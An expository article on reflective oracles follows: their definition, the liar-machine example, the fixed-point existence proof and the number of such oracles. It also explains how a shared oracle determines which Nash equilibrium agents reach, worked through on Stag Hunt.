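# Equilibrium selection and non-uniqueness among reflective oracles

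## Mutual prediction and the definition of a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle is an idealised device from theoretical computer science that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that returns correct answers to some class of questions, even if no real computer could work them out. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, used the device to give game theory a foundation in which players are ordinary parts of the world and need no special place in the description of a game. Many different oracles fit their definition, and when several agents reason with the same oracle, the choice of oracle determines which of several stable outcomes they reach.

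### Why two programs cannot both predict each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code. Neither program flips coins, so each has one definite move. Suppose also that each correctly predicts the other's move and plays the best reply. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails. But the first, foreseeing tails, would have played tails as well, and then the second would have switched to heads. All four combinations of moves fail in this way, because in each the loser could have predicted its opponent's move and won by switching.

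If two programs playing a game each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever chooses a move, because the first starts by simulating the second, which starts by simulating the first. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, described this problem in 1987. He observed that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly well, but it cannot do so while taking part in the game.

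More computing power of the usual kind does not help. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with one can work out what any ordinary program will do, including whether it loops forever. But the opponent has one too, and a halting oracle covers only programs that do not use it. A stronger oracle could cover those as well, but the players would then use the stronger oracle and the same problem would arise. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same regress in the theory of prediction. For any deterministic oracle, an optimal predictor over the hypotheses that the oracle makes available produces forecasts that no program can compute with that oracle. The next oracle up makes those forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and no program can compute the optimal predictor for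 the larger class with the new oracle.

### Equilibria and two running games

Game theory resolves Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a pure strategy puts all its probability on one action. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy, possibly mixed, so that no player gains by changing only its own. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Unless q is exactly 1/2, the first player has a single best reply, and the second player would then gain by always showing the opposite side. So the only equilibrium has both players at 1/2, where each is indifferent between its two actions.

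An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for anyone. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. How inefficient an equilibrium can be depends on the game, as two examples show. In both, each player chooses either action 1, which is cooperative, or action 0.

| First player, second player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
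|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| 0, 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, action 0 means defecting, and it always yields exactly one unit more than cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even if mixed strategies are allowed. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, and they cannot both do better than that by randomising independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the test for this in a symmetric game, which is that the reward for joint cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Here the reward is 3 and the average is 2.

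In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Joint stag is an equilibrium, and so is joint hare, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare does best by hunting hare too. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, so both choices have an expected payoff of 3. Only joint stag is Pareto-efficient, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect it over the other two. Economists call the problem of choosing among them equilibrium selection.

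### Beliefs about equally capable opponents

Classical game theory usually assumes that players will reach an equilibrium. A Bayesian player would have to learn to do so, starting with a probability distribution over its opponents' strategies and updating it on what they do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if each initially gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because it calls for an interestingly wide class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, and a best responder usually has to be more powerful than whatever it responds to. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty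 with strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief over this class is also in the class, but this stops being true if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. For two decades the known solutions were toy classes of this kind, alongside several impossibility theorems. Reflective oracles supplied the first large class, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) later filled gaps in the proof and extended it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same construction for learning agents that must predict other learners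 while those learners predict them.

### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and can query an oracle O and continue according to the answer, which is always 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It represents the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability above or below p.

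Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. Take first the machines that halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call O *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query about such a machine:

- if P(M = 1) > p, then O answers 1 to the query (M, p) with certainty;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O answers 0 to the query (M, p) with certainty.

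Neither condition applies when P(M = 1) equals p. On such a boundary query, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them at random with any probability. Each call uses fresh randomness, even when a program repeats a query, so a list of probabilities, one for each query, describes an oracle completely.

The conditions are deliberately circular. P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when run with O itself, so changing O's answers can change the probabilities those answers describe. One therefore cannot fill in the answers one query at a time. The two conditions test whether the oracle as a whole is consistent.

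Despite the freedom at the boundary, a program can approximate P(M = 1) to any precision by binary search. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. If a threshold equals the true probability, the answer there may be random, but as Wyeth and colleagues point out, the search still converges to the right value. The program cannot, however, establish that the probability is exactly p, which a paradox would require.

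Some machines run for ever on some or all of their coin flips, and for them the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to cover these. In Kusum's formulation, each machine has a single cutoff value q, at least as large as the probability that the machine outputs 1 and no larger than 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle answers as if q were the probability of a 1. Take a machine that consults no oracle, outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise loops. Its cutoff can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle's assignment of the leftover probability to definite outputs is its completion of that machine. (Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the oracle may randomise as it pleases throughout the range, without a single cutoff.)

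Because of completion, a reflective oracle also cannot replace a halting oracle. It answers as if a looping program had produced an output, whereas a halting oracle reveals that the program loops. Leike and colleagues proved that no single machine can use reflective oracles to determine whether a program halts, if it must be right more than half the time on every program and with every reflective oracle.

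### The liar machine

A program can ask the oracle about itself and then do the opposite, so the two conditions might look impossible to satisfy. Fallenstein and colleagues give the simplest such program, a computer-science version of the liar paradox. The machine M puts the query (M, 1/2) to the oracle, asking whether M is more likely than not to output 1. It then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0, so M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). The construction is valid because a program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique.

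Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and there are three cases.

- If 1 − x > 1/2, the first condition requires the answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, which is not above 1/2.
- If 1 − x < 1/2, the second condition requires the answer 0 with certainty, so x = 0. But then 1 − x = 1, which is not below 1/2.
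- If 1 − x = 1/2, the query sits on the boundary, neither condition applies, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

Only the third case remains, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip, and the liar machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. A deterministic oracle could not answer this query consistently.

The definition allows the oracle to answer a boundary query with any probability, but here it must answer 1 with probability 1/2. Any other probability would shift the machine's probability of outputting 1 away from 1/2, and the query would no longer be a boundary query. The same reasoning works for other thresholds. A machine that asks about itself at p and outputs the opposite of the answer must output 1 with probability p, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − p. The oracle's freedom at the boundary therefore depends on how the machine uses the answer.

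### Existence, and what the proof leaves open

We have handled one paradoxical machine, but an oracle must handle infinitely many machines at once, any of which can query it about the others. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle exists.

A candidate for a reflective oracle consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for every machine, a supposed probability that the machine outputs 1. At this stage the two lists need not be consistent with each other, so the space of all candidates includes many that fail the definition. This space is a cube with infinitely many dimensions. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate, and compact, meaning that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges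 to a candidate.

The next step is a map that takes each candidate to a set of corrected candidates. The corrected answer to a query (M, p) is 1 if the old candidate assigned M a probability above p, and 0 if it assigned one below p. If the two are equal, any answer probability from 0 to 1 is allowed, so the map yields a set instead of a single point. The corrected probability for a machine is found by running it for one step. If the step is an ordinary computation, the new value is the old value of the state the machine moves to. If the step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new value is the average of the old values of the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's bias or by the old candidate's answer probability. If the machine has already halted with a 0 or a 1, the new value is that output.

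A fixed point is a candidate that belongs to its own set of corrections. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, a post on a related version of the device, Fallenstein (2015) says that one oracle reflects another if it gives correct information about the other, and that an oracle is reflective if it reflects itself. At a fixed point, induction on the number of steps shows that each machine's listed value is at least its true probability of outputting 1 and at most its true probability of not outputting 0. If a machine is sure to halt with a 0 or a 1, these bounds are equal, so the listed value is its true probability of outputting 1. The bounds differ for a machine that may loop, and the listed value between them is the completion.

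An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point if each set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex, and the map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence of their corrections converges too, the limit of the corrections is a permissible correction of the limit candidate. The boundary rule ensures that the map meets both requirements. If a machine's listed probability approaches p from above, the corrected answers are all 1, so 1 must be permissible in the limit, where the probability equals p. If the probability approaches p from below, 0 must be permissible there as well, and convexity then requires every value between 0 and 1 to be permissible.

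The liar machine gives a one-dimensional example of the theorem. If the original answer x is below 1/2, the corrected answer is 1. If x is above 1/2, it is 0, and at x = 1/2 it can be anything in the interval [0, 1]. The graph therefore has a vertical segment at x = 1/2, and this segment crosses the diagonal, where the corrected and original answers agree. If the rules allowed only a definite 0 or 1 at x = 1/2, the graph would lack this segment and there would be no fixed point.

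The proof does not construct a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm whose finite approximations converge to one, but an observer cannot tell at any stage how close the approximations are.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't determine how many there are. For example, a map that sends every point to the whole space meets the theorem's conditions, and every point is a fixed point of that map. John Nash used the same theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, but a game can have several, as Stag Hunt does with three.

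## How many reflective oracles there are

There are as many reflective oracles as there are real numbers. The definition leaves some answers open in three ways, which three very short programs illustrate.

### Three programs with more than one consistent answer

The program Coin flips a fair coin and outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It makes no queries, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the oracle does. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to the query (Coin, p) if p is below 1/2, and 0 if p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability r from 0 to 1. Unlike with the liar machine, the choice of r does not affect the probability that Coin outputs 1.

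The program Loop runs for ever without any output, so its cutoff can be any number from 0 to 1. An oracle assigns a cutoff to each program's code, so a second program that also loops for ever could have a different cutoff. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can complete two programs differently even if they have exactly the same output probabilities.

The program Echo queries the oracle on (Echo, 1/2) and outputs the answer. It is the liar machine without the reversal. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, Echo outputs 1 with probability x, and there are again three cases.

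- If x > 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1, which is consistent.
- If x < 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so x = 0, which is also consistent.
- If x = 1/2, the query is a boundary query, and the answer probability 1/2 is consistent.

So the probability that Echo outputs 1 must be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle. The correction map from the existence proof gives the same result. The map's graph for the liar machine falls from 1 to 0 and crosses the diagonal once. Its graph for Echo rises from 0 to 1, with a vertical segment at x = 1/2, and meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1.

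A program that queries itself at more thresholds can have a larger number of consistent probabilities than Echo. For example, if a program finds its own probability of outputting 1 by binary search and then outputs 1 with that probability, every number from 0 to 1 is consistent.

### From a few answers to a whole oracle

Each of these choices concerns queries about a single program, and even an unusual answer about Coin leaves it possible to answer every other query consistently. This follows from a second part of the existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. For any oracle O, reflective or not, and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O. The proof is the fixed-point argument already described, except that the correction map copies O's answers outside R.

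This extension theorem does not guarantee that the copied answers are correct, because they describe programs running with O, and the same programs might behave differently with O′. Wyeth and colleagues give a condition under which this cannot happen. Suppose a set of programs is closed, meaning that its members query the oracle only about each other, if at all. Choose answers about these programs that meet the definition, and let R consist of all queries about other programs. The programs in the closed set never make a query in R, so they behave the same way with O′ as with O. The chosen answers therefore remain correct, and O′ is reflective on every query. Wyeth and colleagues compare this step to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

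Coin forms a closed set by itself, so for every r from 0 to 1 there is a reflective oracle that answers 1 to (Coin, 1/2) with probability r. Different values of r give different oracles, so there are at least as many reflective oracles as real numbers. Programs and rational thresholds are both countable, so a countable list of real numbers describes an oracle completely. There are only as many such lists as real numbers, so there are exactly as many reflective oracles as real numbers.

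Loop's cutoff gives the same number of reflective oracles. Echo does too, even though it has only three possible values. One can write infinitely many versions of Echo that differ only in an irrelevant instruction. Each version queries only itself, so the oracle's choices for them are independent, and an infinite sequence of three-way choices can encode any real number.

### Averages of reflective oracles

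The set of reflective oracles is not convex, although the space of candidates in the existence proof is. Echo always outputs 0 with some reflective oracles and always outputs 1 with others. If we take one of each kind and average their answer probabilities query by query, Echo outputs 1 half the time with the averaged oracle. The table gives the probability of the answer 1 to queries about Echo at three thresholds.

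| Threshold | Echo always outputs 0 | Echo always outputs 1 | Average | Required if Echo outputs 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average passes at 1/2, the only threshold that Echo uses, and fails at the other two. At 1/4, for example, a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, since Echo outputs 1 more than a quarter of the time. One could instead toss a coin once to pick one of the two original oracles and use it for every later call. That would be consistent, but it is a lottery between oracles. A single oracle draws fresh randomness at each call, so its answers cannot be correlated in this way.

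The behaviours that different oracles induce in a program need not form a convex set either, even if the oracles differ only in a boundary answer. The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example with two players. Player A is Coin. Player B has three moves and queries the oracle on (A, 1/2). If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If it is 1, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r.

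With r = 1/2, the three moves have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, and with r = 1, player B always plays move 1. The mixture halfway between these two is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this mixture, because B plays move 1 that often only when r is about 0.79, the square root of 0.625, and the other two moves then have probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%. Kakutani's theorem requires each set of permitted responses to be convex, so a proof about players' strategies cannot simply take a player's permitted responses to be whatever the various oracles would make the player do.

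### The strict and the looser definition

Averaging can also fail for Loop, depending on the definition. Suppose one oracle gives Loop the cutoff 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. At any threshold between these numbers, their average answers 1 with probability 1/2. The strict definition forbids this because it requires a single cutoff at which the answer drops from 1 to 0. Wyeth and colleagues call oracles that meet it "step reflective oracles". The looser definition of Leike and colleagues requires the answer 1 at threshold p only when p is below the probability that the program outputs 1, and the answer 0 only when 1 − p is below the probability that it outputs 0. Loop never outputs anything, so neither condition applies and an oracle may treat each threshold separately. It could answer 0 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.6, as if Loop's probability of outputting 1 were both below 0.3 and above 0.6.

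The two definitions agree about every program that halts with probability 1, so the average of the two Echo oracles satisfies neither. Every step oracle also meets the looser definition, but some oracles that meet the looser definition are not step oracles.

Wyeth and colleagues credit the strict version to Fallenstein and colleagues, whose existence proof produces one cutoff for each program. However, the 2015 paper states the looser conditions for programs that may loop.

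When there is no single cutoff, a binary search for a program's completed probability can end at different points on different runs, so Leike and colleagues use the average end point. For example, if an oracle answers every query about Loop with a fair coin flip, each step of the search keeps the upper or lower half of the interval at random. The end point is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the completed probability is 1/2.

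The looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that a program can approximate some reflective oracle in the limit. But it covers only programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues found it hard to extend. An agent with three actions, for example, needs three completed probabilities that add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues' version of the strict definition has one cutoff for each output and requires the cutoffs to add up to 1. The rest of this section uses the strict definition.

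### Every probability measure is computable with some oracle

The choice of Loop's cutoff can carry any amount of information. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues use programs that read a finite string of past symbols and output the next one. A query now also names the string, and the oracle has a separate cutoff for each string. Multiplying the completed probabilities along a sequence gives a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every finite string.

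Let μ be any probability measure on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and let Loop be a machine that runs forever on every input. The argument has three steps.

1. For each string x, set Loop's cutoff on x to the probability, according to μ, that the next symbol after x is 1. The definition allows this, since Loop never halts.
2. Loop forms a closed set by itself, so the extension theorem supplies a reflective oracle with exactly these cutoffs.
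3. With that oracle, a program can find any of the cutoffs to any precision by binary search, and so it can compute μ.

The measure could put all its probability on the sequence whose nth symbol is 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. With the corresponding reflective oracle, a program can solve the halting problem by asking about a program that loops. This is consistent with the result of Leike and colleagues that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, because their theorem concerns a machine that must succeed with every reflective oracle. The post *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) builds a reflective oracle on top of an arbitrary oracle by repeating the existence proof for machines that can consult the original. The new oracle is at least as powerful as the original, so there is no upper limit on what reflective oracles can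 compute.

No single oracle makes every measure computable. There are only countably many programs, so each oracle makes only countably many measures computable, but there are as many measures as real numbers. The oracles must therefore differ in which measures they make computable, not just in isolated answers. There must be uncountably many different classes of computable measures among them, because countably many classes would cover only countably many measures in total.

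A reflective oracle is limit-computable if some ordinary program produces approximations that converge to every answer probability. Only countably many reflective oracles can be limit-computable, because each needs such a program and there are only countably many programs. Wyeth and colleagues derive a weaker result directly from the argument about Loop, that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. A limit-computable oracle yields only measures whose conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, but μ can be chosen so that its conditional probabilities are not.

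### What all reflective oracles have in common

A measure is estimable if a program without an oracle can approximate the probability of each string to any precision. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for each estimable measure, a single program generates that measure under every reflective oracle. Given a string x, the program estimates the probability of each possible next symbol by dividing the probability of the extended string by that of x, and samples accordingly. The program can fail to halt only if x has probability 0, because the division is then undefined. The oracle completes the program arbitrarily in that case, but every continuation of x already has probability 0, so the measure stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues similarly note that the class of universes they build from completed programs contains every computable universe.

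Each oracle also supplies measures that are not estimable. A predictor *dominates* a measure if it assigns every string at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the measure assigns it. For each reflective oracle, the measures computable with it include one that dominates all the others, and hence all the estimable ones. No estimable predictor could dominate all the estimable measures, because an ordinary program could approximate its forecasts and always output the symbol that looked less likely. The predictor's probability for the resulting computable sequence would shrink towards zero.

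Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether all reflective oracles share any of this extra material. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so anything they all share must have limit-computable conditional probabilities. That leaves a gap between this upper bound and the estimable measures, which are certainly shared.

The same computable translation also handles programs that loop for every reflective oracle. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* gives this translation, which turns any program into one that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 and 1 each at least as often as the original. The translated program runs a randomised binary search on the original's cutoff. Different oracles may divide the probability that the original loops differently between the two outputs.

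### The hypotheses that belong to one oracle

Kusum holds one reflective oracle fixed and studies the class of measures computable with it, treating them as hypotheses about a sequence of bits. The class contains a dominating predictor, which combines all the hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Kusum first proves a closure property, that if a program can compute a new hypothesis from the forecasts of any member of the class, the new hypothesis also belongs to the class. To prove this, Kusum runs the program and uses the oracle to approximate each forecast it requests. Every approximation is stored so that a repeated request gets the same reply, even if a boundary answer would have differed the second time.

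Closure allows the predictor to learn rules that describe only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the standard form of Solomonoff induction, the classical theory of universal prediction, can fail to learn this rule. Kusum's predictor learns it, and the result covers any computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit.

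To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival hypothesis that moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest point in the permitted interval. By closure, the rival belongs to the class, so the predictor dominates it and can do worse than it by only a bounded amount in total. Let d be the distance from a forecast to the interval, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the bounds. Then twice the expected sum of d² over all time is at most (K + C) ln 2, where the constant C depends only on the predictor and the coding conventions. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability 1 for any data source that respects the bounds. The proof works for any reflective oracle, so this guarantee also holds for all of them.

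The converse of closure is that a program could recover every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts alone. Dominance does not ensure this in general. For any measure that gives every string positive probability, Kusum constructs another that stays within a factor of two of it but cannot be computed from the first measure's forecasts. However, one can modify a dominating predictor so that the whole class is recoverable from it. The new predictor follows the original except after strings consisting of some number of 1s (possibly none) and then a single 0. After each such string, it stores one conditional probability v of one hypothesis by forecasting a 1 with probability 1/3 + v/3. A sequence can pass through at most one of these strings, so the change reduces a string's probability by at most a factor of three.

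It is not known whether the original predictor also has this property. The modified predictor stores a forecast for every program, and for any query there is a program that sends the oracle that query and outputs the answer. The modified predictor's forecasts therefore determine all of the oracle's answer probabilities, including the boundary ones.

### Which choices affect behaviour

If two reflective oracles differ on even one query, the program that makes that query and outputs the answer behaves differently with each oracle. So every choice an oracle makes affects some program, but many choices don't affect the programs of interest in a given problem.

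The boundary answer about Coin matters to a program that asks about Coin at exactly 1/2 and acts on the answer, though it doesn't affect Coin itself or the result of a binary search for Coin's probability. In Matching Pennies against Coin, for example, both moves win equally often, and a player might choose by asking this question and doing the opposite of the answer. The oracle's boundary probability then determines the player's mixed strategy. Indifferent players in the games of Fallenstein and colleagues also get their randomness from boundary answers.

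Completions have no effect on a closed set of programs that always halt. This covers Fallenstein and colleagues' players if the game itself always halts. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* considers whether completion could explain the freedom of the player facing Coin, but rejects the idea as unrealistic because the player would have to deliberate forever, and its move would exist only in the oracle's answers about it.

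The oracle's completions matter for a Bayesian player whose beliefs cover all programs, including those that may loop. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that rational players generally cannot learn to predict each other in games such as Matching Pennies. A rational player randomises only if its two actions have the same expected value, and a small random change to the payoffs, drawn from a continuous distribution, gives such a tie probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this change falls outside their setting, which allows only countably many games and strategies. They add that the completions enter the player's beliefs with positive weight, so the oracle can shift the two expected values enough to make them equal.

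With self-confirming programs such as Echo, by contrast, the oracle's choice directly changes what the program does, even though the program always halts. The same can happen when several programs predict each other, as in a game with more than one equilibrium.

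## How the oracle settles which Nash equilibrium is played

To play a game, a program needs a way to turn the oracle's answers into moves. Fallenstein and colleagues start with an agent that makes a single decision alone, then use the same agent as a player in any game.

### An agent that makes one query

The agent is part of a world program, which simulates the environment and returns an outcome. To compare its actions, the agent needs a version of this program, W(a), that takes an action as input. In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, W(0) returns $20 and W(1) returns $15. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, W first draws one at random according to the agent's beliefs. The agent evaluates each action causally, by changing the action and leaving the rest of the program the same.

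A table u gives each outcome a utility, a rational number from 0 to 1. The agent should take whichever action has the higher expected utility. It cannot estimate these expected utilities by running W(0) and W(1), because W may contain other agents that do the same, and then none of them would ever finish.

The agent therefore uses a comparison machine, E. This machine runs W(1) and W(0) once each and then flips a biased coin, so that it outputs 1 with probability

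(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so this is always a valid probability. The agent only submits the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle and takes the action corresponding to the answer.

Averaged over the randomness in W, machine E outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference in expected utility (action 1 minus action 0). This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, so a reflective oracle must answer 1, and below 1/2 if action 0 is better, so it must answer 0. In the example, suppose the utility of $20 is 0.20 and that of $15 is 0.15. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.475, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, (E, 1/2) is a boundary query, so the oracle may give any answer, and any answer is optimal. The agent therefore maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective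 on this one query.

A program could also use the oracle to approximate each expected utility and compare the results, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that this fails when the utilities are tied. A single query at 1/2 always produces a decision.

With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. It can still play any mixture of the actions that tie for best. For example, if three actions tie, the oracle's answer to the first comparison sets the ratio between the probabilities of the first two actions, and its answers to the later comparisons set the probability of the third.

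### Several agents in one world

A game is a world program that contains several such agents. Each player i has its own utility table u_i and its own comparison machine E_i, and its action is the oracle's answer to (E_i, 1/2). Machine E_i fixes player i's action at 1 and then at 0, and in each case runs the other players' programs to get their actions. The machines refer to each other's source code in a circle, but this causes no infinite loop because running a player takes only one oracle call.

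Let s_i be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (E_i, 1/2), which is also the probability that player i takes action 1. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on all the players' queries. We can prove this one player at a time by holding the others' mixed strategies fixed.

- If action 1 is strictly better for player i, a best response must have s_i = 1. In this case E_i outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle is reflective on the query only if s_i = 1.
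- If action 1 is strictly worse, both conditions require s_i = 0.
- If the actions are equally good, every s_i is a best response, and the oracle may give any answer to the query.

The two conditions agree in every case, so all players are best responding exactly when the oracle is reflective on all their queries.

The proof relies on separate oracle calls being independent. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, but here all their randomness may come from one oracle. If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same query, a player in Matching Pennies could make its opponent's query, learn the opponent's move and win every time.

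This shows that every reflective oracle produces an equilibrium. Conversely, for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it, provided that the payoffs do not depend on the oracle. Given an equilibrium (s_1, …, s_n), we start with an oracle that answers 1 to each query (E_i, 1/2) with probability s_i. The extension theorem supplies an oracle that keeps these n answer probabilities and is reflective on all other queries. The comparison machines make only these n queries, so they behave the same under the new oracle. The players' strategies are therefore still in equilibrium, and by the result just proved, the new oracle is reflective on these n queries too. An answer probability can be any real number between 0 and 1, so this works even if the equilibrium probabilities are irrational, as they must be in some three-player games with rational payoffs.

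Wyeth and colleagues extend the result that oracles give rise to equilibria to games with many steps. Their players use the same kind of comparison machine, but it compares the values of two actions given the history so far, assuming optimal play afterwards. The resulting strategies are optimal even after histories that never occur when the players follow those strategies. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, and the requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

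### Stag Hunt under three oracles

Dividing the payoffs of Stag Hunt by 4 puts them in the range from 0 to 1, so hare is worth 3/4, a shared stag 1 and a lone stag hunt 0. Let action 1 be hunting stag, and suppose the other player hunts stag with probability y. Stag then has an expected utility of y, and E outputs 1 with probability

(y − 3/4 + 1)/2 = (y + 1/4)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when y is above 3/4. So the first player must hunt stag if y is above 3/4 and hare if y is below 3/4, and may do either if y is exactly 3/4. The same applies to the second player.

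The consistent possibilities are therefore the game's three equilibria.

| Probability that each player hunts stag | Probability that E outputs 1 | Answer required at 1/2 | Each player's expected payoff (original units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | any | 3 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1 | 4 |

The players' code and utilities are the same in all three rows, and only the oracle differs. Both players would prefer the oracle in the last row, but neither can bring it about. Under the oracle in the first row, a player that switched to stag would hunt alone and get nothing.

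*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses the same payoffs to show how much depends on a hunter's beliefs. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to choose either animal expects only 2 from hunting stag, and so hunts hare. For a pair of hare hunters to become stag hunters, each would have to change its mind about the other, and Skyrms notes that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how or why this would happen. Players that share a reflective oracle do not face this uncertainty, because the oracle answers that determine how they play also give each of them correct beliefs about how the other plays. But the equilibrium then depends on which oracle they share, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not explain why they have one instead of another.

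### Many oracles for each equilibrium

The connection between oracles and equilibria was already clear when Fallenstein was working with an earlier device based on logic instead of programs. In the comments on Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), a reader called cousin_it asked whether different versions of this device corresponded to different methods of equilibrium selection, which would mean that bargaining problems were "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium was outsourced, but described the correspondence as "n-to-1" because each version also contains information about many things besides the game.

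Jessica Taylor, another author of the 2015 paper, who posts as jessicata, instead calls the correspondence one-to-one in *Forum Digest* (2015). This is correct for the players' own queries alone. If a game's payoffs do not depend on the oracle, each equilibrium corresponds to exactly one list of n answer probabilities, and every list that is reflective on those queries is an equilibrium. Fallenstein's description is correct for whole oracles. For example, the oracle's boundary answer about the program Coin does not affect the two hunters. For every value of that answer, there is a reflective oracle under which they both hunt stag, so joint stag alone corresponds to as many oracles as there are real numbers.

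Fallenstein also hesitated to equate oracles with methods of selection. An oracle can't be used to distinguish two methods that choose the same equilibrium, because it records the result but not the reason for it. For example, an oracle that leads to joint stag might come from a rule that favours high payoffs or from one that favours action 1.

### How the game is written

A theory of equilibrium selection usually takes a table of payoffs and returns an equilibrium. A reflective oracle takes programs as input, and many programs describe the same table. Suppose a second pair of Stag Hunt players differs from the first only in an irrelevant instruction. As with the rewritten versions of Echo, the oracle can treat the two pairs independently, so some reflective oracles lead the first pair to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare.

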